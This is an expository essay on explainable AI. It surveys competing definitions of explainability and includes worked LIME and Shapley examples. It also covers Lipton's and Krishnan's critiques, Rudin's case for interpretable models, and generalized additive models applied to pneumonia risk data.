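# What Counts as a Good Explanation of an AI Model: Definitions, Surveys and Evidence

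## What it means to explain an AI model to a person

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of computer science concerned with explaining AI models to people. Holzinger, Saranti and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI Methods*, trace the name to DARPA, a research agency of the US military, and add that the search for answers to "why" is far older. At minimum, an explanation is information that a person receives about why a model produced an output or how the model works. Researchers have built dozens of methods for producing this information, but they still disagree about what else an explanation must do to count as good.

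A model is a function that takes an input, such as the details of a loan application, and returns an output, such as the probability that the borrower will default. The model's parameters are numbers that determine how the input turns into the output. A training program sets these numbers by starting with arbitrary values and adjusting them, over many examples, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

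### Why nobody can read a large network from its numbers

Some models are easy to read. If a model adds three times one input to twice another, its two parameters show exactly how each input affects the output. A neural network instead passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters, applies a simple non-linear function to the results and passes them on. The list of numbers at one layer for a given input is called an activation.

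The first obstacle to explaining a model to a person is the model's size. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the parameters of its language model Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion at a time, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The file takes up 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, and anyone may download it. A person reading one parameter per second without stopping would need about 89,000 years to finish.

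Two other problems are probably worse than size. A single unit in a network (a "neuron") often responds to several unrelated things, so its value has no single meaning. The method a network has learned may also be unfamiliar to people. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Where a person would add and carry, the network used a Fourier transform, which re-expresses numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers worked this out only in retrospect. A reader can therefore know every number in a network and follow every multiplication without understanding what the multiplications accomplish together.

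### What people want explanations for

People often want an explanation so they can find a model's faults. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell internet newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. But an explanation of one output showed that it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%, not much better than chance.

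Someone whose loan application has been rejected by a bank's model cannot contest the decision without some account of the reasons for it, as Christoph Molnar notes in *Goals of Interpretability*, a chapter of an online textbook. Molnar also describes officials who receive a forecast of unusually low water supply and have to decide whether to issue drought plans. Before they rely on the forecast, they want to check the reasons behind it against what they know. People may also want to learn from a model. A network that plays chess or Go may find solutions its developers never anticipated, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes learning from such a model among the reasons for studying its insides.

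One kind of explanation may not serve all of these people. The engineer hunting for a fault can spend a week on it and wants to know about the whole model, while the loan applicant has only one letter to read and wants to know about one case. Molnar says that researchers who propose new methods rarely discuss which goal the methods serve, and admits that he added a chapter on the subject only in the third edition of his book.

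### Explaining one output, explaining the model

A local explanation covers a single output, such as one applicant's refusal, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour in general, such as which entries on the application form matter most across all applicants. Ribeiro and colleagues link this distinction to two kinds of trust, since a person may trust one prediction enough to act on it without trusting the model enough to deploy it. They also warn that an input that matters a lot overall may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa.

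Explanations also differ in where they come from. A model that is interpretable by design has a structure people can read directly, such as a short decision tree, which sorts cases by a few yes-or-no questions. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model that people cannot read, so it can misdescribe the model. This is the main objection in Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which urges people to use models that are interpretable by design. That advice is hard to follow for today's large language models, and most explanation techniques used on them are post hoc, according to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026).

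The boundary between the two categories is less clear than their names imply. A person can read each coefficient of a regression with hundreds of inputs but can hardly take in the whole model. In *Methods Overview*, Molnar would call only very short decision trees and very sparse linear models "entirely interpretable", if any models at all.

### The main forms

Feature attribution gives each of a model's inputs a number for its share in the output. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate it with a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. There are several ways to calculate the numbers, including Shapley values, which use a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

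The same output could also be explained with a rule, such as "if the patient is sneezing and has a headache, the model outputs 'flu', whatever else the record contains". Holzinger and colleagues describe a method called Anchors that searches for such rules and judges them by precision and coverage. Precision is the proportion of cases under the rule that get the same output as the case being explained, and coverage is how many cases the rule applies to. A rule that listed the patient's entire record would have perfect precision but be nearly useless, because it would apply to almost no other patients.

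An explanation by example would show the doctor earlier patients with similar records. For some models, this is a complete explanation. If a classifier gives a picture the most common label among the most similar pictures in its collection, those pictures are the reason for its output. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. For example, the model would have returned "no flu" if the patient had not had a headache.

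The last form of explanation is a written sentence. A language model might write that the patient probably has flu because sneezing and headache often occur together in that illness. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) lists such free-text rationales as a form of explanation alongside the feature-based kind. They are the easiest to read, which also makes them the easiest to believe. Researchers use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is, and a sentence can be very plausible without matching anything the model computed.

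### How a local surrogate works

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016, and it remains among the most widely used explanation methods. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted more than 21,000 papers citing it. LIME fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to imitate a complex one and shows the surrogate in its place. The surrogate is local, meaning that it has to imitate the complex model only near one input.

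As a small example of the whole procedure, suppose a model computes f(a, b) = a × b, and a person who cannot see this formula wants to know why the model returned 6 for a = 2 and b = 3.

1. **Sample near the input.** Take four points around (2, 3): (1.9, 2.9), (1.9, 3.1), (2.1, 2.9) and (2.1, 3.1). Real uses of LIME draw thousands of points at random.
2. **Query the model.** It returns 5.51, 5.89, 6.09 and 6.51. Nothing in this step requires a look inside, which is why the method works on any model.
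3. **Weight each sample by its closeness.** LIME's usual formula is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original input and σ, the kernel width, sets how large the neighbourhood is. The four points lie equally far from (2, 3), so they count equally.
4. **Fit a linear model g.** Choose the g that makes the weighted sum of the squared errors, (f − g)², as small as possible.

The fit can be done by hand. When a rises from 1.9 to 2.1, the average output rises from 5.7 to 6.3, or 3 per unit of a. When b rises from 2.9 to 3.1, it rises from 5.8 to 6.2, or 2 per unit of b. The average of all four outputs is 6. The surrogate is therefore 6 + 3(a − 2) + 2(b − 3), which simplifies to 3a + 2b − 6. The person learns that near this input, a has a weight of 3 and b has a weight of 2.

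At (2.1, 3), the surrogate and the model both give 6.3. At (4, 5), the surrogate gives 16 and the model gives 20. The error is always (a − 2)(b − 3), so it is zero when only one input changes from (2, 3) and grows as both move further away.

For text, the method creates samples by deleting words. Molnar's chapter on the method, *LIME*, uses the example of a YouTube comment, "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", which a model had marked as spam with a probability of 0.99. In the variants shown, the probability stayed at 0.99 when "channel!" remained and dropped to 0.17 when it was deleted, so that word received all the weight. For images, the software greys out patches. The user also limits the number of words or patches in the explanation, because a list of several hundred weights would be no easier to follow than the model.

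The explanation depends a good deal on the width of the neighbourhood. If we add (4, 5) to the four samples and make σ so large that all five points count equally, the best fit becomes roughly 4a + 3b − 11. This surrogate matches the model at (2, 3) and (4, 5) but not at (2.1, 3), where it gives 6.4. The explanation has changed although the model and the input have not. Molnar knows of no good way to choose the width and shows a case in which changing it turns a positive weight into a negative one. For tabular data, the standard software draws its samples around the centre of the training data, not around the input being explained. Two runs can give different explanations because the samples are random. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists most of these old complaints.

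### Three ways for an explanation to fail

The explanation may misstate the model. The formula 3a + 2b − 6 does not multiply a by b, and anyone who uses it at (4, 5) will be wrong by 4. Holzinger and colleagues point out that LIME strictly explains the surrogate's predictions, and the model's only indirectly. A better fit would not fully solve the problem, because a program that looked up its answers in a multiplication table would return the same outputs as one that multiplied, and so would get the same surrogate. Barez and colleagues make the general point that methods of this kind identify which inputs matter but not the computation that links them to the output. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computes, and researchers have proposed several competing tests of it.

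A reader may also misread a surrogate that correctly describes the model in a small region. Seeing a weight of 3 on a and 2 on b, many people would conclude that a mattered more to the result. But the weights are rates of change, and multiplying each by the value of its input, as Molnar's charts do, gives 6 for both. Others might think that an extra unit of a always adds 3, when at b = 10 it adds 10. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem at a larger scale. Engineers give managers a ranked list of influential variables and believe that they have provided a transparent rationale, while the managers want to know what would happen if they changed one of those variables. The ranking does not show this, and a manager who assumes it does may make the wrong decision.

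A reader can also understand an accurate account and be no better off. Suppose a is the hours on a bill, b is the hourly fee, and the customer suspects that somebody recorded the hours wrongly. The customer may understand 3a + 2b − 6 perfectly, including the region in which it holds, and still be unable to tell whether to pay 6.

Researchers have to measure whether explanations leave readers better off. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with a deliberately flawed classifier. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to detect snow. Then they showed ten of its outputs to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw the same pictures with explanations that highlighted the regions behind each output, 3 trusted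 it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations helped by lowering trust in a bad model. I would not rely on the exact figures, because the students were seeing the pictures for a second time and no comparison group looked twice without explanations.

People who study explanation disagree about which of these failures matters most, and they hold four views of what makes an explanation good. The first is that a good explanation is a model simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. The second is that a good explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually computes, whatever the reader thinks of it. The third, which has roots in philosophy and psychology, is that a good explanation answers the question a particular person asked. The fourth is that an explanation should be judged by the understanding it produces, as measured by what people can do after receiving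 it.

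## How the surveys define explainability

According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), lawyers, regulators, philosophers and machine learning specialists all agree that explainable AI is important, but very few of them check whether they mean the same thing by it. Their meanings differ most between machine learning, where researchers use the word "explanation" in a new way, and fields such as law, cognitive science and philosophy, which were already using the word.

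Survey articles are an obvious place to look for a definition of explainability, because their writers have to decide which methods to include. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) reviewed more than 70 surveys of the field, most from 2019 to 2021, and described over 50 in detail. They date the abbreviation XAI to 2004, well before the DARPA programme that made it popular.

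Many of these surveys start from DARPA's stated aim of creating techniques that let people understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage AI systems. That aim describes what the agency hoped explanations would achieve, but it does not define an explanation.

### Who has to understand

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 publications, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) object that DARPA's statement covers understanding and trust but omits other purposes, such as fairness. They base their own definition on a dictionary's, which says an explanation is the details or reasons a person gives to make something clear or easy to understand. They then replace the person with a model, so their first definition of explainability is the details or reasons a model gives to make its functioning clear.

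At this point, they write, "opinions start to diverge". Which details to give depends on the audience, and so does whether those details make anything clear. The final definition therefore begins with the audience. An AI is explainable to a given audience if it produces details or reasons that make its workings clear or easy to follow for that audience.

If this is right, a model can only be called explainable to a particular audience. For example, the surrogate formula 3a + 2b − 6 may be a good explanation for an engineer who knows that it holds only near one input, but a poor one for a customer who doesn't know this.

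Dwivedi, Dave and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, fill in the audiences by dividing the life of a model into two phases. In the "understanding phase", before anyone uses the model in earnest, the audience consists of developers, theorists and data scientists. They want to find errors, see which patterns the model has learned and catch biases in the training data. The "explaining phase" comes after deployment and has four audiences:

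- Users, who have to decide whether to act on an output. In an insurance company, this group takes in the staff who use the tool, the director and the clients.
- Consumers, who need explanations simple enough to use without help.
- Businesses that put the model to work, a group in which the survey also counts judges, police officers and doctors.
- Regulators, who audit the system and trace the decision back when an output turns out to be false.

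The groups overlap, since an insurer's client is presumably also a consumer. The names of the phases are a little odd because they suggest that engineers understand models while everyone else receives explanations, but a rejected loan applicant wants an explanation in order to understand. Still, the lists are more specific than most definitions. Holzinger and colleagues mention only "human experts" when they state the goal of the field. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, a manifesto of 28 open problems, Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2024) name a much broader audience that includes developers, designers, regulators and members of the general public.

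### Whether an explanation has to be accurate

The surveys are much less explicit about accuracy. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues come close to requiring it in their list of terms, where they link explainability to an interface that is both comprehensible to people and "an accurate proxy of the decision maker". Their final definition omits the word "accurate". Read literally, that definition would let a bank satisfy its customers with a clear but false story. One could fairly read the definition as excluding such a story, because a false story gives no reasons for the model's functioning. But that reading leaves readers to supply the accuracy condition themselves, and researchers constantly argue about that condition.

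*A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) defines explaining more strictly, as indicating with precision which features or high-level concepts a system used to generate its predictions. LIME explains a surrogate rather than the model itself, so it would meet this standard only as far as the surrogate fits the model. Holzinger and colleagues note that the quality of the explanation depends largely on the quality of this fit, and that a good fit may need dense sampling and a lot of computation.

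They apply a similar standard to written explanations of image classifiers. A sentence can describe a picture correctly without explaining why the network classified it as it did. One method they cover tries to solve this by training the sentence generator both to write sentences relevant to the predicted class and to include words that distinguish that class from the others. This improves on plain captions, but a sentence about how two species of bird differ is not evidence that the classifier used that difference.

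Another kind of accuracy concerns the world outside the model. Dwivedi and colleagues make a mistake about this that many readers of explanations probably make too. They generate four counterfactual explanations for a patient whom a model has classed as having heart disease, and all four lower the number of affected blood vessels from 2 to 0. They conclude that the most important way to change the patient's condition is to reduce the number of blocked vessels, for instance by angioplasty. But the counterfactuals show only what would change the model's output, so they are not a reason to recommend angioplasty, though cardiologists may well have good reasons to do so.

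*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a case from earlier work in which this inference can go badly wrong. Researchers trained a model to predict the risk of death from pneumonia, and it assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, because they had received more aggressive treatment. A counterfactual explanation of a high-risk output could therefore faithfully state that the predicted risk would have been lower if the patient had had asthma.

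Longo and colleagues report an argument that researchers in explainable AI often put comprehensibility ahead of complete and faithful explanation, and that this is acceptable in most cases. On that view, people usually need a "satisficing" explanation, one that is good enough for the purpose, and can save the full account for cases that urgently require it.

### How the surveys sort methods

Holzinger and colleagues wrote their overview of 17 methods for beginners, especially engineers and data scientists who have to pick one. For each method, they explain how it works and discuss its strengths and weaknesses, usually with a link to the code.

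The 17 methods have different standards of success. Anchors should produce rules with high precision and coverage. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through a network, dividing the output among the units of each layer, and requires the shares in every layer to add up to the output. The GraphLIME paper tests whether its method, a version of LIME for networks that process graphs, can detect useless features, recognise untrustworthy predictions and identify the better of two classifiers. Another paper, on a method for agents that learn by trial and error, considers how satisfied people were with the explanations. These standards may all be reasonable, but they give no way to rank the 17 methods.

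Methods can even produce the same form of explanation and mean different things by it. Shapley values, which the SHAP method uses, give each input a share in the output, calculated as follows:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (p − 1 − |S|)! / p! ] × (e(S ∪ {i}) − e(S))

Here p is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that does not contain i, and e(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. The sum runs over all such sets. The method reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much the output changes when input i is revealed, and averages this change over every possible order.

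The calculation needs a rule for any input that the method has not yet revealed, and Holzinger and colleagues mention two. The first sets the missing input to zero. In the earlier model f(a, b) = a × b, with a = 2 and b = 3, if the method reveals a before b, the output stays at 0 until b appears and then jumps to 6, so b gets all the credit. In the other order, a gets all the credit. Averaging the two orders gives each input a credit of 3.

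The second rule is to average over the data. Suppose a and b vary independently and each has a mean of 1, so the output starts at 1. Revealing a first moves the output to 2, and revealing b then moves it to 6, so a gets a share of 1 and b gets 4. In the other order, the output moves to 3 and then to 6, so b gets 2 and a gets 3. The averages are now 2 for a and 3 for b.

LIME gave a weight of 3 to a and 2 to b for the same output of the same model. The three calculations therefore rank a above b, equal to b and below b, though none of them contains an error. LIME's weights describe how fast the output changes close to the input. Shapley values describe how the output got from a starting point to its current value, and the two rules use different starting points. All three sets of numbers would fit a definition of explanation as "details or reasons" that make a model's functioning clear. Holzinger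 and colleagues also warn that additive explanations like these can mislead people into thinking that the model itself behaves additively.

Dwivedi and colleagues arrange methods in a tree. One branch covers ways of exploring the data, another covers kinds of model, and two more cover "feature-based" and "example-based" techniques. A large table then marks each method as global or local, as tied to one kind of model or usable on any, and as belonging with white-box or black-box models. (A white box is a model people can read directly, and a black box is one they cannot.)

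The tree is useful as a list, but its categories are not very reliable. It puts the Shapley value among the feature-based techniques and Kernel SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, among the example-based ones. Tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, are listed as black boxes in the tree but as white boxes in the table. The table also marks Integrated Gradients as usable on any model, but Holzinger and colleagues correctly note that it does not work on decision trees. The method adds up a model's rates of change along a path between two inputs, and a decision tree's outputs change in jumps.

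Schwalbe and Finzel classify the properties of methods instead of the methods themselves. These properties include whether a method needs access to a model's internals and whether its explanations are local or global. This approach avoids assigning each method to exactly one category, and it suits someone who already knows what the application requires. They do not cover how to establish those requirements, which they call a wide and important field of its own.

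### Words that trade places

Researchers usually reserve "intrinsic" for models that are interpretable by design, and contrast it with "post hoc". Dwivedi and colleagues reverse the terms. In the accepted manuscript, they call white-box models "post-hoc" and black-box models "intrinsic", saying that developers achieve black-box models by limiting a model's complexity. They kept the reversal in the version that *ACM Computing Surveys* published in January 2023.

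The reversal is almost certainly a slip, because elsewhere the article describes explanation schemes for neural networks as post hoc and white-box techniques as "intrinsically more explainable". Even so, a beginner relying on this survey would learn the terms backwards. The eleven authors, the reviewers and the copy editors all failed to correct it, which suggests that experienced readers do not rely on these terms very much.

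Researchers deliberately differ on whether "interpretable" and "explainable" mean the same thing. Graziani and colleagues collected definitions from the technical literature and found six groups of researchers who treat the two words as equivalent and eight who separate them. Their introduction cites Lipton's paper as an example of interchangeable use, but their review of related work cites it as an example of a clear distinction.

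Researchers who distinguish interpretability from explainability define the terms differently. Rudin uses "explanation" only for post-hoc accounts, which may be unreliable. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define interpretability as a passive characteristic of a model, how much sense it makes to an observer, and explainability as anything the model does to clarify its workings. Schwalbe and Finzel treat interpretability as more demanding than explainability, since it requires both that someone can explain the model's decisions and that a person can understand the model's purpose.

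To try to settle the matter, Graziani and colleagues invited 18 experts from the technical and social sciences to an online round table in April 2021. They also traced the main terms back to their roots, mostly Latin. Including lawyers and sociologists was sensible, because none of the earlier taxonomies they reviewed had considered how policymakers use the terms. The etymology seems less helpful. Their own example is "clue", which once meant a ball of thread, but knowing this does not help anyone decide what counts as a clue.

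About a year and a half after the proposal appeared, Longo and colleagues still found no explicit agreement on many of the terms. They saw consensus only on the distinction between local and global explanations, and they chose to avoid "interpretability" and "transparency" altogether. Some of the paper's 19 authors had already published definitions of their own. Holzinger and Samek had worked on the overview of 17 methods, and Del Ser and Herrera had worked on the survey with Barredo Arrieta.

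### What the surveys leave untested

All of these definitions mention understanding, or something close to it, but none requires the obvious check of giving the explanation to some people and finding out whether they understand.

| Survey | Explainability, in paraphrase | Names an audience? | Requires faithfulness? | Requires a test with people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Giving details or reasons that make a model's functioning clear to a given audience | Yes, in the definition itself | Not in the final definition | No |
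| Schwalbe and Finzel | Making the context, the model or the evidence for an output accessible so that a person can understand it | Only "a human" | Not stated | No |
| Holzinger and colleagues | Enabling experts to understand the factors behind a decision | Human experts | Not stated, but discussed for some methods | No, but they call for measurement |
| Graziani and colleagues | Indicating precisely which features or concepts a system used | No | Yes, in effect | No |
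| Dwivedi and colleagues | Techniques that let people understand models and trust them appropriately | Seven groups, in two phases | Not stated | No |
| Longo and colleagues | Making certain aspects of a system understandable to people | Developers, designers, regulators, users | Not stated | No |

A definition can reasonably leave out how to measure what it defines. This omission matters more when a survey goes on to recommend methods because they are easy to understand.

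Dwivedi and colleagues say that lay people easily understand the logic of partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes with one input. They call individual conditional expectation plots, which draw a separate line for every case, "far more intuitive", but they describe no experiment in support of either claim. For the model a × b, a partial dependence plot for a would show a single line with a slope equal to the average of b, which would hide the fact that the slope depends on b. An individual conditional expectation plot would reveal this, but with a thousand cases it would have a thousand lines. It is hard to guess which plot a lay reader would understand better. The survey has a section on evaluation metrics, but it covers how to measure a model's performance. The practical advice near the end is to engage with all stakeholders and find out which explanations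 they need.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues are more open about the difficulty. They think it is hard to measure objectively whether someone has understood, and easier to measure how far a method has simplified a model, for example by counting the parameters it removed. They admit that this does not work for visualisations or for explanations in ordinary language, and they leave general measures of quality as an open challenge. Even where parameters can be counted, the count does not measure understanding, since a person still cannot read a network that has been cut from a billion parameters to a hundred million.

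Holzinger and colleagues point engineers to two tools for evaluating explanations without human participants: Quantus, a collection of metrics, and CLEVR-XAI, a set of test images for which the correct explanation is known. They wait until their outlook section to ask researchers to measure how well an explanation gives a particular user causal understanding in a particular setting, a quality Holzinger calls causability.

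Schwalbe and Finzel report that the field now accepts the need for evaluation. They adopt a scheme that divides metrics into those that use real people doing real tasks, those that use people doing simplified tasks, and those that use no people. But only two of the 12 conceptual reviews they group by main focus concentrate on evaluation. Longo and colleagues cite a finding that too few empirical studies test whether explanations work.

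### Whether one concept lies behind the word

Perhaps the surveys disagree because explainability is not a single concept. Lipton noticed in 2016 that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the term. Lipton concluded that the term was ill-defined and that people were using it for several distinct ideas, rather than sharing a definition that nobody had written down.

Three of these ideas are forms of transparency, which concerns how a model works:

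- Simulatability: a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, and can prove, for example, that it will arrive at a unique solution.

A model can have some of these properties and lack others. If a linear model has 10,000 inputs and each is a plain fact, such as a patient's age, its training is well understood and every weight has a meaning, but nobody could calculate its output by hand in a reasonable time. If an engineer replaces the 10,000 facts with five complicated mathematical combinations of them, the calculation becomes easy but the weights lose their meaning. A very small neural network may be simple enough to calculate by hand, even though its training is not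 guaranteed to succeed on a new problem.

Simulatability can mean that a person can follow the model through one case or that a person can take in the whole model. A decision tree that applies 20 yes-or-no tests to each case can have more than a million end points. A person can follow one case through it in a minute or so but could not take in the whole tree. Lipton therefore rejects the common claim that linear models, rules and decision trees are interpretable by nature, and argues that a compact neural network could be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules.

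Decomposability also has a limit, because the weight on a single input depends on what else is in the model and so isn't simply a fact about the world. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity. People in those groups are at greater risk of flu and may also be more likely to get vaccinated.

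Post-hoc explanations, such as a written sentence, a picture or a similar case, can be informative without showing how the model works. Lipton points out that human decision-makers are interpretable only in this sense. We cannot trace how a colleague's brain reaches a decision, and people may decide by different processes from those they use to explain. Asking for AI systems to be "as explainable as a person" therefore means asking for plausible accounts after the fact, and Lipton warns that developers could end up optimising for such accounts. Plausible accounts can be false; universities, for example, have attributed admissions decisions to qualities such as "leadership" when the real reason was race or gender.

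### Whether anyone needs the concept

Krishnan takes the objection further in *Against Interpretability* (2020), arguing that "interpretability" and related terms have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a proposed technical property captures the concept. For example, someone might propose a short list of rules as the formal definition of an interpretable model. To judge that definition, we would need an independent idea of what it should match, and Krishnan argues that we do not have an adequate one.

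Krishnan then argues that people who want interpretable models often want something else, such as a justified decision or one that does not discriminate, and that interpretability is only one possible means to it. Treating a lack of interpretability as the problem hides the other solutions. A regulator worried about discrimination in lending could compare refusal rates and later defaults across groups of applicants without an explanation of any single output. Krishnan recommends discussing these ends directly where possible.

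This works better for some ends than for others. A rejected applicant can't learn from a comparison of refusal rates whether the bank had the wrong income on file. Lipton suggests that to contest a decision, people need clear reasoning based on falsifiable claims, and a way to have the decision changed if those claims are false. It is difficult to see how a bank could provide this without telling the applicant something about why the model produced its output, which is an explanation in the minimal sense. Krishnan seems right to criticize the term but too quick to dismiss the need for explanations.

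Philosophers have not settled the question either. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks are explainable and offer a general theory of interpretability. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, reviewed the philosophical literature and still listed clarifying the notion as the first of four tasks for philosophers.

### Defining the purposes one at a time

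Lipton argues that people who make a claim about interpretability should fix a specific definition. If they claim a form of transparency, they can show directly that the model has it. If they offer a post-hoc explanation, they should state its objective and give evidence that the explanation achieves it. "Interpretability" then needs no single meaning, just as "healthy" can mean different things for a diet and a heart without confusing doctors.

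If an explanation is meant to help engineers find faults, researchers can plant a fault in a model and compare how many engineers find it with and without the explanation. The experiment with wolves, huskies and snow came close to this but had no group working without the explanation. If an explanation is meant to help people contest decisions, researchers can put a false entry into some applicants' records and see whether the explanation helps them notice it. An explanation could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other without contradiction.

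Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that explaining a model is meant to make it understandable to the people concerned, so explanation has no well-defined goal without a prior account of understanding. Defining each purpose by a task avoids this problem by treating success at the task as enough. But an applicant might find the false entry by following a checklist, without knowing how the model used it. Success at the task won't be enough for someone who thinks that understanding is valuable in itself, or that it will help in situations nobody has tested.

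Separate definitions also make it easier to see when purposes conflict. Lipton notes that the company behind the FICO credit score chose a simple kind of model partly because it was interpretable, and that borrowers can improve some of its inputs at will. For example, requesting a higher credit limit while spending the same amount improves their debt ratio but not their ability to repay. An explanation that reveals this is accurate and useful to an applicant, but if the applicant acts on it, the lender's score becomes a worse predictor of repayment.

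## The view that a good explanation is a model simple enough to follow

FICO, the credit-score company, ran a competition in 2018 in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. The organisers didn't ask for a model that people could read because they didn't expect anyone to be able to build one. Cynthia Rudin and colleagues entered a readable model and won a prize with it. According to Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, readable models predicted defaults on FICO's data as well as black boxes did.

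Rudin thinks this mistake is common, and that people who need to understand a model should usually build one they can read. The model is then its own explanation, so nobody has to check whether a separate explanation matches it. The proposal mainly concerns high-stakes decisions and the search for faults. Rudin gives no general definition of "readable", because what makes a model readable depends on the subject. For tables of data, a readable model is usually one with few inputs, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

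### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin's main argument concerns explanations that are themselves models, such as the surrogates that LIME fits:

1. Suppose the surrogate matches the black box on every input. Then it can replace the black box, and nobody needs the original.
2. Suppose it does not match everywhere. Then it is wrong about some inputs.
3. A person with one case to decide usually can't tell whether that case is one of them. If the surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and nothing marks which one.
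4. So that person cannot rely on the explanation, and has no good reason to trust the black box because of it.

The third step depends on the reader. An engineer can run both models on the case and compare the outputs, but a defendant or a loan applicant normally can't.

A surrogate model can match a black box's outputs and still explain them wrongly, because two models can agree for different reasons. Rudin imagines a black box that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could imitate the black box fairly well using race. The explanation given to a defendant would then be that the prediction was due to being black, even though the black box does not use race. Rudin believes ProPublica, a news organisation, made this error about COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica's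 journalists fitted a linear model that included race to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

The first step does not always hold, because a statement such as "This model never uses the applicant's postcode" can be completely true, and useful, without being a copy of the model. The argument therefore works against surrogates but not against every statement about a black box. Rudin separately objects that partial accounts often leave out too much. For example, a saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most affect an output, but for one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

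Readable models also have practical advantages. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently, about 73% of forms will contain an error. Rudin compares COMPAS with a machine-learned list of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar error rates. Neither uses the seriousness of the current charge, which a judge can see by reading the rules but may never learn about COMPAS.

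### One curve per feature

Three rules can only sort people into a few groups. A generalized additive model, or GAM, makes finer distinctions and is still readable. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here x₁ to xₚ are the features, such as a patient's age and temperature, and E[y] is the expected outcome, such as the probability of death. Each f is a curve that turns the value of one feature into a score, and β₀ is a baseline. The link function g puts the expected outcome on a scale where scores can be added. For a probability p, g is usually the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If all the curves are straight lines, the model is an ordinary linear or logistic regression.

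In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained a model of this kind on data from pneumonia patients. The baseline score is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. An age of 86 adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If every other score is zero, the total is −0.85, and the predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^0.85), or about 30%. A doctor could work this out with printed curves and a calculator, and see how the prediction would change if the fever went down.

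Because each curve depends on only one feature, a curve for a plus a curve for b can't equal a × b, the earlier example, unless g is a logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition. Researchers therefore often add terms that depend on two features at once, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), and draw each as a heat map. The pneumonia model has ten of these terms. One shows that cancer raises the risk of death most in the youngest patients.

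### The asthma rule

The data came from a project in the mid-1990s that wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor.)

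Another program learned readable rules from data on the same patients. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, it produced the rule behind Lipton's asthma example, that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors on the project said this was probably a real pattern in the data, because doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor and usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

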